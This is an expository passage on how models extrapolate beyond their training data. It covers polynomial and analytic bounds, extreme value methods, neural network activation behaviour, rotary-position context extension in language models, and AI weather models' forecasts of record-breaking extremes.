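Suppose both constants are 3 and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.01, W is 0.006 and the penalty is 0.035. If they extend to 1.5, W is 0.29 and the penalty is 1.7. More training data can reduce the first term of the bound but not the penalty. W also grows with the number of input variables. With 100 variables, extending each range by 10 percent gives W = 0.58 and a penalty of 3.5.

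These bounds are pessimistic because they assume so little. A Lipschitz target may well drift steadily away from the model outside the data, and a bound for all Lipschitz targets has to allow for that. A smaller class of targets can have a better bound.

### Extrapolation with many inputs

Adcock and colleagues extend the ellipse argument to functions of many inputs, even infinitely many. They scale each input to run from −1 to 1 and give it its own Bernstein ellipse, which extends a distance e_i = (ρ_i + 1/ρ_i)/2 − 1 beyond 1. A number b_i describes how irregularly the target may depend on input i. The target must be analytic, and at most 1 in size, for every choice of ellipses that keeps within a budget B:

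b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + b₃e₃ + … ≤ B

If b_i is small, input i can have a large ellipse without using much of the budget, so the target is very smooth in that input.

Now suppose someone wants predictions for a region where input i runs from −ω_i to ω_i. Let u_i = ω_i + √(ω_i² − 1), as in the one-dimensional case, and let p be a number between 0 and 1. The theorem requires that

Σ b_i·(u_i^(2/p−1) − 1) < B

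and that the products b_i·u_i^(2/p−1) shrink quickly enough as i grows. If both conditions hold, there is a method whose largest error anywhere in the region shrinks, with high probability, at least as fast as (m/log⁴ m)^(1−1/p), where m is the number of exact examples.

A smaller p gives a faster rate but makes the conditions stricter. With p = 1/2, the error shrinks like 1/m, apart from the logarithm. Extending every range by 10 percent then requires the b_i to add up to less than 36 percent of B. With p = 2/3, the error shrinks only like 1/√m, but the b_i may add up to 70 percent of B.

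This bound depends on how much two candidate models that nearly agree on the training distribution can disagree in the new region, and it has no penalty for distance. For general polynomials, the disagreement can be far larger in the new region. The Chebyshev polynomial T_15, for example, is about 5,700 times larger at x = 1.2 than anywhere between −1 and 1. Adcock and colleagues show that for targets in their class, k well-chosen polynomial terms are enough for a good fit and magnify differences by a factor of at most √k. The error in the new region can then go to zero as the training set grows, even if all the test inputs lie outside the training range.

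They call their result a "blessing of high dimensionality". With one input, the error inside the data shrinks exponentially as the degree rises, and stable extrapolation loses this exponential rate. With many inputs, the error shrinks only like a power of m even inside the data, and extending all ranges by the same suitable factor leaves that power unchanged. So extrapolation loses less with many inputs partly because the error inside the data was already shrinking more slowly. The advantage also depends on later inputs mattering less and less, so adding more equally important inputs would not help.

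For very smooth inputs, the ranges can grow without limit. If the b_i are small enough overall and fall like i^−4, and input i extends to √i, the error shrinks roughly like m^−1.25, compared with m^−3 inside the training range.

Measurement errors still limit the accuracy the theorem can guarantee. If each output may be off by χ and p = 1/2, the smallest error bound it gives is proportional to χ^(2/3), so measurement errors of one millionth lead to a bound of about one ten-thousandth. Adcock and colleagues suspect that a different method or a sharper analysis could improve this exponent.

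### Experiments on wings and fluids

The method in the theorem is impractical because it would have to try an enormous number of sets of polynomial terms. The theorem also covers neural networks, but only ones specially constructed for a region chosen in advance. Adcock and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with ordinary methods that do not use information about the test region.

One target was a standard ten-input formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Because the formula is explicit, they could calculate how far each input can go before the analytic region ends. The limit is between 2.1 and 9 times the training range for nine of the inputs, and the tenth has no limit. They trained a network on inputs inside the training range and tested it on regions that extended a given fraction of the way to these limits. In every region the error fell as a power of the number of examples,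 but it fell more slowly for larger regions. The squared error was far below the Wasserstein distance between training and test inputs.

For two smaller formulas, the error also fell more slowly with the number of training examples, m, when the test inputs went beyond the training range. For an electrical circuit with six inputs, it fell like m^−0.40 inside the training range and like m^−0.19 when every range was 30 percent wider. Halving the error takes about 6 times as many examples in the first case and 38 times as many in the second. For a piston with seven inputs, the rate went from m^−0.44 to m^−0.21 when the ranges were 40 percent wider.

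The second main experiment used the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A Fourier neural operator, a network that turns one function into another, learned to predict how a two-dimensional flow develops from its initial pattern of swirls. It was trained on smooth patterns and tested on rougher ones. At every level of roughness, the error again fell as a power of the number of training examples, though more slowly for rougher patterns. In a related test on flow through porous material, a network trained on smoothly varying material also improved, though slowly, on material made of separate uniform patches.

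These results show that the general bounds are far too pessimistic for such problems. They are weaker evidence for the new theorem, which does not cover the networks in the experiments or the unbounded random patterns in the fluid tests. The theorem can also understate how far extrapolation works. One family of functions with 32 inputs is analytic up to 3 times the training range. The theorem guarantees convergence for these functions only up to 1.34 times the range, but a polynomial method still converged at 1.8 times.

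### Where the condition is plausible

The strongest candidates for prediction beyond the data are computer simulations of differential equations whose solutions depend analytically on their parameters. Adcock and colleagues list diffusion and heat equations, equations on regions whose shape varies, and several problems with given initial conditions. Engineers often train a fast model to imitate a slow simulation of this kind, so the training outputs contain only small numerical errors.

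The condition fails for any target that jumps, such as the density of water at its boiling point. Medical and social data are also poor candidates, because they are usually noisy and there is no reason to expect the target to be analytic. Even for a suitable simulation, the values of b_i and B are usually unknown. The method in the theorem doesn't need them, but without them a user cannot check whether the theorem covers the region of interest.

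### A known equation

A known equation, like Hooke's law for the spring, can support predictions much further from the data than analyticity can. Without air resistance, a cannonball fired at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance v²/g, where g is the strength of gravity. A ball that lands 367 metres away when fired at 60 metres per second would therefore land 431 metres away at 65 metres per second. If the measured distance is 1 percent too large, the prediction is also 1 percent too large at any speed, whereas in analytic extrapolation the error grows faster than the answer.

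As with the spring, the equation may stop holding in the new region, in this case because air resistance matters more at higher speeds. Researchers also build partial physical knowledge into neural networks. Adcock and colleagues note that these methods are largely empirical, and they leave open whether such methods allow better guarantees than analyticity alone.

### Regular behaviour of extremes

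Extreme value theory makes an assumption about rare values instead of the whole function. For most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape γ. If a share q₀ of values exceeds the threshold s, the level that a much smaller share q exceeds is approximately

s + (σ/γ)·[(q₀/q)^γ − 1]

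Suppose a river's flow exceeds 100 cubic metres per second on 5 percent of days, with σ = 20 and γ = 0.1. By the formula, the flow exceeds 272 on one day in 10,000, which may be well above anything in a record of 1,000 days. With γ = 0.3, the answer is 463. Such a record contains only about 50 days above the threshold of 100, so γ can be hard to estimate precisely.

This assumption lets us estimate how often extreme outputs occur, but predicting the output for an extreme input requires another assumption. In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) first rescale the input and output so that both follow the same standard distribution. In many cases, the median output for large inputs is then close to a simple, nearly linear function. Their method estimates this function from the largest examples and extends it beyond the data. They prove a bound on the relative error outside the data, which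 Engelke and colleagues say holds up to a distance that depends on the number of examples.

A similar result holds for classification. Engelke and colleagues describe work by Jalalzai and others, who assume that the inputs in each class follow a regular pattern at large values. Far from the centre, the best classifier then depends only on the proportions between the inputs. After suitable rescaling, for example, it gives (200, 100) and (400, 200) the same label, so the larger examples in the training set can guide predictions for still larger ones.

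### A restricted form of noise

Most regression models add noise to the output, so that Y = g(X) + η. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, assume instead that the noise acts on the input, so that Y = g(X + η). An input recorded as 2 may then produce the output g(2.5), which gives information about g at 2.5.

Suppose g(x) = x², the training inputs run from 1 to 2, and noise between −0.5 and 0.5 is added to each input before g is applied. Outputs at x = 2 then range from 2.25 to 6.25, and the largest of them equals g(2.5). Recognizing this requires knowing how large the noise is. That can be worked out from the outputs at x = 1, which reach up to g(1.5), because the data also contain inputs around 1.5. The method therefore has to fit the whole distribution of outputs at each input, because fitting only the average would discard this information.

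Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, their method recovers g up to the largest training input plus the largest possible noise, here 2.5. They assume that g is nonlinear, twice differentiable and always increasing or always decreasing, and that the noise is symmetric. More noise in the input extends this range, but noise added to the output does not, because it only blurs g at inputs already in the data.

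In a test on air pollution, networks trained on the lowest quarter of the measurements of one pollutant were used to predict another at higher levels. Their predictions stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range before drifting, whereas those of ordinary networks with the same architecture scattered widely immediately outside it.

The assumption is natural when the recorded input differs randomly from the one that affects the output, but ordinary measurement error in the output violates it. Shen and Meinshausen analyse a quadratic target with noise that violates the assumption and data at only two inputs, and find that their method approaches a straight line. That is safer than an arbitrary curve, but a user who sees a straight line cannot tell whether the target is straight or the assumption is wrong. A third option is to allow noise in both the input and the output, as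 *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) does.

### New combinations of familiar parts

A new case may combine parts that each occur in the training set. Suppose researchers have tested two drugs separately and want to predict their joint effect. If the effects add up, the separate tests are enough, but drugs often interact. If the response is e^(x₁+x₂) for doses x₁ and x₂, it is 1 without drugs, 2.7 with one unit of either drug, and 7.4 with one unit of both. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline of 1 would predict only 4.4.

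*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) uses noise to find such interactions. Its model is the sum of a separate effect for each input and one or more nonlinear functions, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. In the drug example, noise added to the doses spreads the responses more widely where they are higher. This pattern is visible in the single-drug tests and suggests an exponential response.

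Šola and colleagues prove that tests with one active input at a time determine the response to every combination, if the model is right and the interaction part always rises or always falls with the noise. They applied the method to drug combinations and to choosing the settings of learning algorithms. For drugs, the guarantee covers only doses within the range tested for each one. They note that their neural network version does not enforce all the theorem's conditions.

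Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, make predictions outside the training range by combining a familiar starting point and a familiar change in a new way. In their cannon example, the training shots have speeds from 30 to 60 and the target requires 65. The model starts from the known trajectory at 60 and applies a change of +5, learned from pairs of slower shots.

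The method still has to assume something about how the effect of a change depends on the starting point. By the formula above, going from 50 to 55 metres per second adds 54 metres to the distance, from 55 to 60 adds 59, and from 60 to 65 adds 64. A model that applied the last observed increase unchanged would fall 5 metres short, so it has to learn how the increases grow and assume that they keep growing that way. Ousherovitch and Wang report large improvements over existing methods on several kinds of task, but stress that their method works only where tasks are related in a way that can be learned from the training examples.

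## What do trained models predict outside their data?

Most models in everyday use give a prediction for every input, even though nobody chose an assumption for them to extrapolate with. Far from the data, the form of the method determines the prediction. Suppose three common methods learn y = x² from exact examples at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

If a decision tree gives each example its own box, its last cut is at 0.75, and every larger input shares a box with the example at 1. So the tree predicts 1 at both x = 3 and x = 3,000. Decision trees and random forests predict averages of training outputs, so their predictions can never be above the largest training output or below the smallest.

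A Gaussian process combines a prior, which is a probability distribution over functions, with the examples. The prior mean is usually zero, and a kernel k(x, z) sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. For the standard kernel exp(−(x − z)²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length-scale, the prediction is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the examples, as in the Gaussian kernel machines described earlier. With ℓ = 0.5, the nearest example to x = 3 is four length-scales away and the kernel value is only 0.0003, so the prediction is almost back at the prior mean. With a longer length-scale, the prediction still returns to the prior mean, but farther from the examples.

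A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w·x + b), which is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. The output of a network of such units consists of straight pieces, and the outermost pieces continue forever. If the network joins the five examples with straight lines, it keeps the last slope of 1.5 and predicts 4 at x = 3. As the examples get denser, the last slope approaches 2 and the prediction approaches 5.

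| x | x² | Decision tree | Gaussian process | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.0005 | 4 |

With a different kernel, (1 + xz)², the Gaussian process can learn only quadratics, so three exact examples are enough for it to predict 9 instead.

### Why ReLU networks become linear

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its prediction must eventually become linear along any direction from the origin, but this does not show how far from the data that happens. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves how fast two-layer networks approach linearity in the idealized case that the neural tangent kernel describes, where an infinitely wide network starts with random weights and learns by infinitely small steps of gradient descent. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of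 the network's prediction approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks like 1/t with the distance t.

The proof treats the trained network as a weighted sum of features from its random units. Each feature is linear until its unit switches on or off. On a straight path outwards from the origin, a unit switches at most once. If w and b have the same spread, about 3 percent of the units switch beyond distance t = 10 and about 0.3 percent beyond t = 100. The share that switches between t and t + 1 falls like 1/t², while the effect of each switch grows only like t. The remaining change in slope is therefore of order 1/t.

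The final slope depends on the training data and can differ between directions, so the network need not be linear overall. For example, |x| has slope 1 to the right of the origin and −1 to the left.

Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths and learning rates, and fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99 percent of the variance, so the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside that range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they successfully extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every direction from the origin.

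Even a linear target requires suitable training data. In the idealized case, 2d examples are enough for a target with d inputs if there is one along each of d perpendicular directions and one along each opposite direction. With two inputs, the examples could be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The opposite directions are needed because a unit that is on at (1, 0) may be off at (−1, 0), so the slope on one side does not determine the slope on the other. If the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, the prediction at any point converges to the true value as the number of examples grows.

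In experiments, errors outside the data were much larger when one input never varied in training or when some inputs took only positive values. Xu and colleagues suggest that such gaps help explain why accidental correlations in the data hurt extrapolation. If every camel in an image collection stands in a desert, the training set has no examples in the direction "camel without desert".

### Other activation functions

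Tanh and sigmoid units level off for large positive and negative inputs. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove that a network of such units with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input grows. But the theorem does not imply that the network levels off at the edge of the data. Rocha and colleagues fitted a sigmoid network to x² between −3 and 3, where x² is at most 9, and its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

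Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A single GELU unit is flat on one side, but a network usually contains some units that are flat on the left and others that are flat on the right, so its output keeps growing in both directions. This happened in 14 of the 15 networks that Rocha and colleagues trained on x². One network with 64 units predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000.

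Networks extrapolate best when the activation function resembles the target function. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target if the training range was wide enough. Networks whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic target with two layers but not with four, because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

Layer normalization, which shifts and rescales the activities in a layer to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, also removes most of the growth with distance from the data. For example, it turns activities of 3 and 1 into 1 and −1, and does the same to 300 and 100. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected prediction bounded for every input. Without it, some training sets make the prediction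 grow indefinitely. In their experiments, small networks continued the local trend without layer normalization and soon levelled off with it.

A bounded prediction is safer when the output controls something like the voltage of a robot arm. It is not generally more accurate, because a network that levels off cannot continue even a straight line. Networks with many inputs often behave similarly. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and others on eight datasets, in which predictions far from the data tended towards the constant that would minimize the average training error.

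### Building in the right structure

A change of representation can turn a curved target into a straight one. For positive x, y = x² is the same as log y = 2 log x. A ReLU network that receives log x and predicts log y therefore only has to continue a straight line, and after training on x between 0.1 and 1 it can predict 9 at x = 3. Some networks for arithmetic use logarithms because they also turn multiplication into addition. Logarithms would not straighten x² + 1, so the designer has to know something about the target's form.

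Repeating patterns allow a similar change. If a model receives the hour as a point on a circle, 15:00 tomorrow has the same coordinates as 15:00 today, so the model can predict tomorrow's value without extrapolating in time. But its predictions are then the same every day and miss any long-term trend. Networks with cosine units can also extrapolate a cosine function beyond the training data, but Xu and colleagues used them with only one or two inputs because such networks are hard to train with more.

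Dakhmouche and Gorji tested a less specific change, in which the model adds up several sigmoid networks with different numbers of layers. On a sine target, the mean squared error outside the data fell from 1.172 with a standard network to 0.082. The standard network did worse than predicting zero everywhere, which would give an error of 0.5 over whole periods. But on a tanh target, the new design raised the error from 0.0018 to 0.0076. Their theorem shows that each of the combined networks becomes constant far from the data, so the improvement on the sine cannot last at every distance.

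Building a symmetry into a model removes the need to extrapolate over some variables but not others. For example, the strength of a star's gravity depends on the distance r from the star, not the direction. A model that receives only r gives the same prediction at every angle, including angles with no training examples. It still has to extrapolate when r is larger than any in the data.

Rocha and colleagues generalize this into the rule that a predicted quantity is subject to the limits of every fitted component it depends on. They apply the rule to networks that learn an energy function and combine it with the laws of motion. The laws guarantee that the learned energy stays constant, but the predicted path still depends on the fitted function, so it can be wrong.

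### Graph networks that follow an algorithm

The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, repeatedly updates each node from its neighbours, as the graph networks for molecules do. If D(v) is the current shortest distance from the start to node v, and w(v, u) is the length of the link from v to u, each step computes

new D(u) = min over neighbours v of [D(v) + w(v, u)]

Suppose node u has two neighbours at distances 4 and 7 from the source, joined to u by links of length 5 and 1. The new distance to u is the smaller of 4 + 5 = 9 and 7 + 1 = 8, which is 8. If the network is built to take the minimum over neighbours, the learned part only has to add two numbers, which is a linear task. If the network instead sums its neighbours' contributions, as most do, the learned part has to imitate the minimum, a nonlinear task that ReLU networks extrapolate badly.

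Xu and colleagues propose that a network extrapolates well when its design contains the nonlinear steps and leaves only linear ones to be learned. They tested this on graphs with sizes, structures and link lengths absent from the training data. Networks with a built-in minimum found shortest paths more accurately than those that added up contributions. A built-in maximum similarly helped networks find the largest number of links at any node.

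For this second task they also prove that a simple network learns the right answer, provided the training graphs are varied enough. A set of rings is not varied enough, because every node in a ring has two links. In a third test, on objects that attract each other by gravity, they gave the network the inverse-square term as an input. This made the remaining task linear, and predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances improved.

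These changes helped much less inside the training range, where an ordinary network can approximate the nonlinear steps. Good accuracy inside that range is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right structure for data outside it.

### Does extrapolation require the exact rule?

*The Extrapolation Problem*, a forum post, claims that no amount of data can make today's neural networks extrapolate. The theorem about linear targets is a counterexample. Rocha and colleagues defend a more careful claim, that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its computation is "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. The model's parts and operations must correspond to those of the process, so that the two agree on every allowed input. For x², a program that multiplies x by itself meets this condition, but a function made of straight line segments doesn't,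 however well it fits the data.

Whether a model extrapolates successfully appears to depend on the form of the target function. A ReLU network that learns |x| from an interval around its corner at x = 0 extrapolates with essentially no error, because |x| consists of two straight pieces. The same kind of network fails on x². The training data must also show every piece, so training on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth is not enough to predict the other 47. In another example, a system that learns logical rules was trained on the integers from 0 to 6 and found a program that works for integers of any size.

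A model that only approximates the true rule can still predict accurately outside its data. As the previous section described, Adcock and colleagues prove that for certain analytic targets, the error over a region wider than the one the data covers goes to zero as the number of training examples grows, even though the fitted polynomial generally never matches the true rule exactly.

A weaker guarantee holds for all Lipschitz targets. In *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, Hong and Kratsios (2024) construct ReLU networks for a target with Lipschitz constant L on a unit cube. Outside the cube, the error is at most L times the distance to the cube, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n, where n sets the size of the network. With L = 3, the first term is 0.03 at a distance of 0.01. A larger network does not reduce it, so the guarantee is useful only near the cube.

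Even on x², an approximate model's error grows gradually outside the training range. If a ReLU network has learned the function up to x = 3 and continues in a straight line with the correct slope of 6, its error beyond that point is (x − 3)². This is 0.01 at x = 3.1 and 9 at x = 6.

Rocha and colleagues would accept a counterexample only if an approximate system agreed exactly with the target under a shift chosen by an adversary. That standard makes the claim nearly true by definition, since a model with no error must compute the target. The claim doesn't help someone decide how far outside its data they can use a model that only needs to be accurate to within, say, 1 percent.

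The difference between exact and approximate rules matters more when a model feeds its own predictions back in as inputs. An exact rule adds no error at any step. If an approximate rule adds an error of 0.0001 at each step and can double the error already accumulated, the upper bound on the total error after 20 steps is about 105.

### Texts longer than those in training

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Many models mark the order of tokens with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of numbers by angles proportional to a token's position. The attention score, which controls how much one token influences another, is then a sum of sine waves that vary with the distance between the two tokens.

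In LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in 2023, each attention score is a sum of 64 waves. The fastest repeats about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Meta trained the model on texts of at most 2,048 tokens, over which the slowest wave turns by 14 degrees. In a text of 8,192 tokens it turns by up to 54 degrees, so most of its angles are outside the range covered in training.

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, show that a sum of such waves can stay roughly between −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048 and exceed 8,000 further out. The Chebyshev polynomials in the previous section behave the same way. Chen, Wong and colleagues scaled all positions to fit the trained range instead of continuing to new ones. To extend the window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, they divided every position by 4, so token 6,000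 gets position 1,500.

Neighbouring tokens are then 0.25 apart instead of 1. These fractional distances did not occur in training, but they lie between distances that did. Because the waves are smooth, the straight-line bound limits how far the score at a fractional distance can be from the scores at the whole numbers on either side. Chen and colleagues calculate that this bound is at least 600 times smaller than the bound for distances beyond the trained range. Both are upper bounds, so the actual errors need not differ by that factor.

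The table gives their results for LLaMA 7B on books, with a window of 8,192 tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, and a value of 7 corresponds to guessing among seven equally likely tokens. The original model scored 7.20 with its original window of 2,048 tokens.

| Positions | Further training | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | None | Above 1,000 |
| Squeezed | None | 16.10 |
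| Squeezed | 200 steps | 7.12 |
| Squeezed | 1,000 steps | 6.95 |
| Continued | 10,000 steps | 7.69 |

In another test, the models had to find a five-digit number in a long filler text. After 200 steps of training, models with squeezed positions could find it at any distance in windows of up to 32,768 tokens. In models with continued positions, the usable distance grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens, even after 10,000 steps.

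Squeezing also hurts performance on short texts, because it crowds their positions together. On a test of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 76.1 percent to 73.2 percent with the window of 8,192 and to 64.7 percent with 32,768. Losses on four other tests were smaller.

A later method, from *YaRN* (2023), leaves the fastest waves alone, squeezes the slowest fully and squeezes those in between by intermediate amounts, according to the survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025). The fastest waves need no squeezing because they already pass through all their angles many times within the trained length.

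### What current models do

*LeRoPE* (2026) reports that models with rotary embeddings still degrade sharply beyond their trained length unless someone rescales the waves. Many developers now combine rescaling with training on longer texts, so the model has less to extrapolate. The developers of A.X K2 first slowed the waves and then trained the model on texts of 32,000 and later 128,000 tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that this gave better retrieval than interpolation alone. The developers use YaRN only to go further, to 256,000 tokens.

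Rescaling is also unnecessary in layers that attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, because distances there never exceed the trained range. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) extended a model's window from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens by applying YaRN only to the layers that attend to the whole text, which worked better than slowing the waves in every layer.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that Kimi K3, an open model with a window of one million tokens, has no position codes to rescale. Most of its layers instead process the text in order and carry a running memory of fixed size. According to third-party research notes titled *Kimi K3*, its developers raised the length of the training texts in four stages from 8,000 tokens to one million, so its long window is not a case of extrapolation.

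Small models provide a clearer test of extrapolation. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained models with 376 million to 1 billion parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens. Some parts of each model used rotary embeddings and others had no position codes. For longer texts, they restricted the rotary parts to the nearest 4,000 tokens and let the others attend to the whole text. They also raised the attention scores as the text grew, because attention is divided among more tokens in a longer text, whatever their positions. This worked much better than a form of interpolation without further training. A related design found a single hidden item in texts of 64,000 tokens with 100 percent accuracy, although finding one item is much easier than using the whole text.

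Larger models also predict less reliably beyond the trained length. In *Shuffle the Context* (2026), a Llama model with standard fine-tuning that used YaRN to exceed its trained window scored 42 at 128,000 tokens and 24 at 256,000. Training on a wider range of positions can reduce such losses. In one comparison in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), drawing positions at random during training raised the average score on longer texts from 59.3 to 72.7.

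## Can AI weather models forecast record-breaking events?

Weather offers an unusually well-documented test of extrapolation, because records fall somewhere every year and forecasters archive what each model predicted beforehand.

AI weather models learn from past weather instead of calculating future weather from the equations of atmospheric motion, as physics-based models do. In the usual training, described in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a neural network receives the state of the whole atmosphere at one time and learns to predict the state 6 to 24 hours later. For longer forecasts, it takes its own output as the next input. The training set is about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most developers use ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for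 Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) defines a heat record as a temperature above the highest value in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. A mild day in a Siberian January can therefore be a heat record. The paper defines cold and wind records in the same way. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, but a single heatwave can account for many heat records because it covers many cells.

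### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet. For one version, they removed every atmospheric state in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-step scale. For a control version, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms.

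They tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. The control forecast the storms' intensification fairly well. The version trained without strong storms forecast some intensification at first, but the pressures it forecast barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When it started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training set, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Yet it predicted ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of cyclones about as well as the other versions.

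The training set still included low pressures, because Sun and colleagues had kept storms outside the tropics, whose pressure often falls below 988 hectopascals. But those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The training set had no examples of such low pressure together with the other features of a strong tropical cyclone.

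Removing the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin harmed the forecasts less. The model forecast that unseen Category 5 storms in that basin would intensify, and it predicted pressures well below 970 hectopascals for many of them. In the Western Pacific, it did about as well as the fully trained version on 3 of 13 storms.

A different kind of model has produced storms more extreme than those in its training set. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a generator of rainfall scenarios for southeast Texas after removing the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from their data. They then gave it the first hours of each removed storm and asked for extreme continuations. For a typical storm, 34 percent of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and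 peak intensity. Because the researchers asked for extreme storms, this does not show that the model could forecast which storms will become extreme.

### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. All four are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time instead of a range of possibilities. The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather in 2020. But HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made).

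The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated the ones that did occur. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. HRES also underestimated the largest heat and wind records, but by much less. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

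### Locally new and globally new events

In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data of two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS. Both models forecast the rain up to eight days ahead. Sun and others later attributed these forecasts to dynamically similar events from other regions in the training set, and called this transfer between regions "translocation" (reported in Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*).

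If this explanation is right, the forecast was an extrapolation relative to Dubai's own records but an interpolation within the model's global training data. The model's input is the state of the atmosphere, and the states that preceded the Dubai rain may have been close to training examples from elsewhere. Those examples help only if the network treats similar storms in different places as similar. The cyclone experiment suggests that FourCastNet does this to some extent, which surprised Sun and colleagues because its inputs implicitly contain information about the region.

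A temperature of 40°C was unprecedented in London in July 2022, but it is ordinary in much of the Sahara, so a global model's training data include many examples of such heat. Models' errors on local records therefore do not show that those events were new in every respect. An event can also be rare in the training data without breaking a record. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

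### What a perfect forecast of the mean misses

Many deterministic AI models learn by minimizing squared error, which leads them to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given everything known today, the temperature in three days is normally distributed with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The chance of a record is then 16 percent. A model that predicts the mean perfectly will forecast 38°C every time this situation occurs, so it will miss every record.

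The table compares this forecast with two others. One is a value drawn at random from the correct distribution, which is roughly what a single run of an ideal physics-based model would give. The other is always 41 degrees. Errors are root-mean-square errors in degrees.

| Forecast | How often it predicts a record | Error on all days | Error on record days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 38 | Never | 2.0 | 3.2 |
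| Random draw | 16% of the time | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Always 41 | Always | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Judging forecasts only on events that turned out to be extreme rewards exaggeration, because it ignores false alarms. The worst forecast overall can therefore score best on record-breaking days. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Selecting extreme events also makes a perfect forecast of the mean look as if it had an upper limit. On days above 40, the average temperature is 41.1, so the forecast of 38 is 3.1 degrees too low. It is 4.7 degrees too low on days above 42, and 6.6 degrees too low on days above 44. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result and concludes that underestimation that grows as events get more extreme is not by itself evidence that a model fails to extrapolate.

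This argument can explain why the AI models predicted too few records and why their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. It does not explain why HRES had smaller errors on record days. In the example, a random draw and the forecast of the mean both average 38 on those days, and the random draw has the larger typical error. HRES must therefore have had another advantage, such as better information, a tendency to predict extremes too often, or a closer match to the data used to judge it.

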